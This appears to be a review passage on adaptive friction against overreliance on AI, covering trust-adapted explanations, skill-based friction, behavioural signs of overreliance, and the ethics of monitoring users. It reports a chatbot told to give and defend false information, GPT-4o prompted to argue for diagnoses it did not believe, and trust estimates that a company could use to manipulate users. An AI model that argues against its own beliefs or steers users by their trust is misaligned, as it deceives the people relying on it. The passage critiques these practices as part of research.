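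Explanations generally helped less when the AI gave them at every disagreement. Constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate. With the overconfident AI, people who saw counter-explanations every time did worse when their trust was high than people who saw none.

This last result suggests that some of the benefit of adapting comes from intervening less often. Both versions of the AI gave a counter-explanation when trust was high, but people using the non-adaptive version had already seen many others. Separating the effect of rarity from that of timing would have required another group that saw as many counter-explanations as the adaptive group, but at random moments.

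Comparing groups only at moments of high trust can also mislead, because those moments may come from different kinds of people in each group. People were randomly assigned to groups, but their trust changed as they worked, and the explanations may have affected it. Averaging the results by person showed similar trends, but most of the comparisons at low or high trust then had fewer than 10 people.

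### What "up to 38%" means

The paper's abstract reports a reduction in inappropriate reliance of "up to 38%". That was the largest reduction from showing supporting explanations when trust was low, and the smallest was 9%. The 38% figure also provides little evidence about friction, because these explanations were meant to help distrustful people accept correct advice. The largest reduction in overreliance itself was 23%.

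A test with a real LLM gave a more modest result. Sixty people answered the science questions with help from Llama 3.1 8B, and half of them received explanations adapted to their trust.

| | No intervention | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Underreliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Overreliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Total inappropriate reliance at low or high trust | 83.5% | 68.2% |
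| Correct final decisions at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

Total inappropriate reliance fell by 15 percentage points, or 18% of its starting level, and both figures are well below 38%. The result is still encouraging because overreliance and underreliance both fell where the researchers wanted them to.

The LLM worked through each question ten times and gave the most common answer. If the user's trust was high, it also showed her a counter-explanation, taken from an attempt that had reached the other answer. If all ten attempts agreed, it had no counter-explanation to show. A trusting user would therefore get no warning about the LLM's most confident errors, even though her trust, not the LLM's doubt, triggered the counter-explanations.

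### Can an agent tell how much a user trusts it?

In these experiments, people told the AI how much they trusted it. Srinivasan and Thomason also tested five ways to estimate trust from the record of each session. One of them updates a score τ after each answer:

τₜ = *r*(2*a*ₜ − 1) + (1 − *r*)τₜ₋₁

Here *a*ₜ is 1 if the AI's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* sets how quickly the score changes. The score starts at 0. If *r* is 0.3, the score rises to 0.3 after a right answer and then falls to −0.09 after a wrong one.

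On 900 new decisions, the estimates' correlations with reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. The estimates were worse at identifying moments of high or low trust, and no method had an F1 score above 0.50 for either. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of target moments that the alarms catch, and a perfect detector scores 1. A detector that scored 0.50 and raised as many alarms as there were moments of high trust would miss half of those moments, and half its alarms would be false.

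A deployed agent would probably do worse, because at least four of the five methods require knowing whether the AI's earlier answers were right, and a booking agent often can't find that out. How often people used AI also didn't help identify who would overrely on it, since overreliance ranged only from 27% to 30% between frequent and infrequent users.

An agent could ask users how much they trust it. People who rated their trust after every decision relied on the AI about as much as people who didn't, so asking seems to do little harm. But a trust rating after every reply would itself be a friction turn, and users would soon tire of it.

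Trust may also vary less in ordinary use, where people seldom learn that an answer was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people trusted LLMs from the start and relied on them less only when they received feedback about the LLM's failures. Without such feedback, most users' trust might stay high enough to trigger an intervention nearly every time, and the agent would then behave much like the version that always intervened.

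Srinivasan and Thomason point out that high trust is also reasonable when an AI is much more accurate than its user. Their simulated AI was no better than the participants, so a trust rating of 9 or 10 was usually too high. The same rating might be correct for a very reliable booking agent.

### Adapting to skill

Collins and colleagues adapted friction to what users know rather than how they feel about the AI. Their 100 participants first took a quiz with five questions on each of four topics. They then answered 40 more multiple-choice questions, 10 per topic, and could press a button to see the AI's answer. If a user had outscored the AI on a topic, a second button appeared, with a question about whether she really wanted to see the answer and a comparison of her estimated score out of 10 with the AI's.

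The answers came from an older OpenAI model, and the researchers added errors on two of the topics so that it would do badly enough to trigger friction.

| Topic | AI's accuracy | People who got friction | People's accuracy without friction | People's accuracy in the friction group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US foreign policy | 30% | 42 | 40% | 46% |
| Mathematics | About 30% | 49 | 67% | 66% |
| Computer science | 60% | 12 | 55% | 58% |
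| Biology | About 90% | 0 | 67% | 67% |

People in the friction group looked at the AI's answers significantly less often on all four topics, and their accuracy didn't change significantly on any of them. The comparison of scores may have contributed more to this drop than the extra click did. One participant said they didn't click because of "being told the AI would mostly get it wrong".

The biology result shows that friction can affect people's use of an AI on topics where the friction never appears. Nobody outscored the AI on biology, so nobody saw the second button there. People still consulted the AI less, even though it was right about 90% of the time and they were right only 67% of the time. They may have assumed that an AI that was bad at mathematics was bad at everything, or the comparison may have made them more confident in themselves. A booking agent that keeps questioning its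 own train times could similarly make users less willing to use its accurate advice about hotels.

The paper's formula for triggering friction has the opposite sign to its text:

friction(*x*) = **1**[LLM > User]

Here **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true, and LLM and User are the scores on the question's topic. As printed, the formula adds friction when the AI is better than the user. The text says the reverse, and the table supports this, since nobody got friction on biology, the AI's best topic. The condition should read User > LLM. The paper also gives the size of the friction group as 47 in one place and 53 in another. It must have been 53, since 49 of its members got friction on mathematics.

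Five questions are too few to establish that someone knows more than an AI. The AI was right about 30% of the time on mathematics, so two correct answers out of five were enough to beat it. With four options per question, a person who guessed every answer would have a 37% chance of getting at least two right and would then be told that she was better than the AI.

A system could reduce this problem by updating its estimate as the user works. The researchers adapted their interface from Modiste, a tool that tries different kinds of support and learns which ones help each person (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*). Like estimating trust, this learning is easiest when the system can find out which answers were right.

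### Signs of overreliance in mouse and keyboard use

An agent could also track what users do with its answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of 77 people from two universities. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised an article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen.

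The researchers had told the chatbot to give specific false information and defend it if anyone objected. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance by counting the planted errors that remained in the final answer. For the ranking, they compared people's scores with and without the chatbot.

Software cut each recording into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and grouped similar ones. This produced 154 groups, of which 54 passed the researchers' checks and 18 had notably high or low overreliance. From these, the researchers identified five patterns.

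| Behaviour | Task | High overreliance | Low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and pasting | Trip | Five or six times a minute, without editing | One to three times, sometimes with editing |
| Reading the task first | Summary and trip | Not seen | Scrolled through the task at the start |
| Returning to the chatbot | Ranking | Checked its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
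| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and phrases |
| Pausing before a prompt | Ranking | Hesitated, then asked a follow-up question | Not seen |

The last pattern is the most surprising because friction is meant to encourage pausing and asking questions. Members of one participant's group asked questions such as "But there is no air on the moon?" but still tended to accept the chatbot's false answers. They might have done better with a chatbot that could admit a mistake. Even so, an agent can't assume that a user who hesitates will catch the error.

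These patterns are far from usable for live detection. Liu and colleagues acknowledge they have too little data to build a predictive model, and they don't report how often an alarm based on the patterns would be right. No pattern appeared in all three tasks. The analysis also assigned each window the person's score for the whole task, so it can't show when that person accepted an error.

A more basic problem is that the study didn't measure how people responded to correct information. Copying a correct paragraph without editing it is efficient, so the patterns may only distinguish people who use AI heavily from people who use it lightly.

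The researchers suggest possible responses, such as highlighting names and numbers when someone pastes a lot of text, but they didn't test any. A highlight would do little harm after a false alarm. They also suggest limiting how fast people can scroll, which would annoy careful users too.

An ordinary chatbot would have even less information, because it sees only the conversation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation records show what users say next but little about their beliefs or later decisions. If the traveller writes "Great, cancel it", the agent can't tell whether she has just read her ticket.

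### Should an agent monitor its users?

An agent has to collect information about a person to adapt to her, and she may not want it to. Liu and colleagues' participants agreed to let a browser extension record them, and the researchers promised to keep the data anonymous and use it only for research. A commercial agent would need to link its records to each user. An employer could then use those records to judge which workers think for themselves, even though the measurements are too unreliable for that.

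An agent can adapt to a user without keeping a profile. It could estimate the user's trust from the current conversation alone and delete the estimate afterwards, or let the user choose how often it asks. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the AI is modelling their trust. Disclosure lets people object, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Users who trust the AI too much may also be the least likely to ask for more checks.

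### Is it honest to argue against your own answer?

Srinivasan and Thomason had GPT-4o write the explanations for their main experiments. For the doctors' task, they asked it for convincing reasons why a diagnosis might be wrong "even if you believe" it was right, and for convincing support for diagnoses it didn't believe. An AI that chooses which argument to show based on the user's trust is trying to steer her, and two doctors who trust it differently could get opposite impressions of the evidence about the same patient.

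The counter-explanations are easier to defend, because a human adviser can also honestly recommend something and mention the best objection to it. GPT-4o was prompted to make clear that it still favoured the diagnosis, as in "While I think acute laryngitis is the correct diagnosis". The test with Llama went further by drawing the counter-explanations from reasoning the model had produced while answering the question.

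The supporting explanations are harder to justify. A doctor with good reason to distrust a wrong AI diagnosis would read a persuasive argument for accepting it. Srinivasan and Thomason say they don't condone misrepresenting an AI's beliefs to manipulate users, but their prompts allowed GPT-4o to argue for claims it might have considered false. A deployed agent could avoid this by giving only reasons it had used or could support with evidence.

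The same estimate of trust could also serve a company's interests. A booking company could reassure users whenever their trust fell and stay silent when it was too high. Forced pauses are harder to misuse this way because they contain no claims. They also helped trusting users with the science questions.

### Is it fair to slow some people down more than others?

Adapting friction to the user means some people do more work for the same answer. Collins and colleagues warn that if expertise differs between groups protected by discrimination law, their method would give some groups more friction than others. Similarly, if a method targets trusting users and older people, for example, trust an agent more, they'll have to answer more of its questions.

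Treating all users the same doesn't produce equal results. When Buçinca and colleagues gave everyone the same forcing steps, people who enjoyed effortful thinking seemed to benefit more on the harder task. Collins and colleagues add that leaving an interface unchanged is also a choice, but that doesn't settle who should decide how much friction each user gets.

Whether extra questions are unfair depends partly on whether they help the people who answer them. If older users answer twice as many questions and avoid twice as many serious mistakes, they may welcome the extra questions. If the agent has misjudged how much they trust it, the questions only waste their time. A developer can check by comparing, for each group of users, how many questions the agent asks, how many mistakes those questions prevent, and how often they lead people to reject a correct answer.
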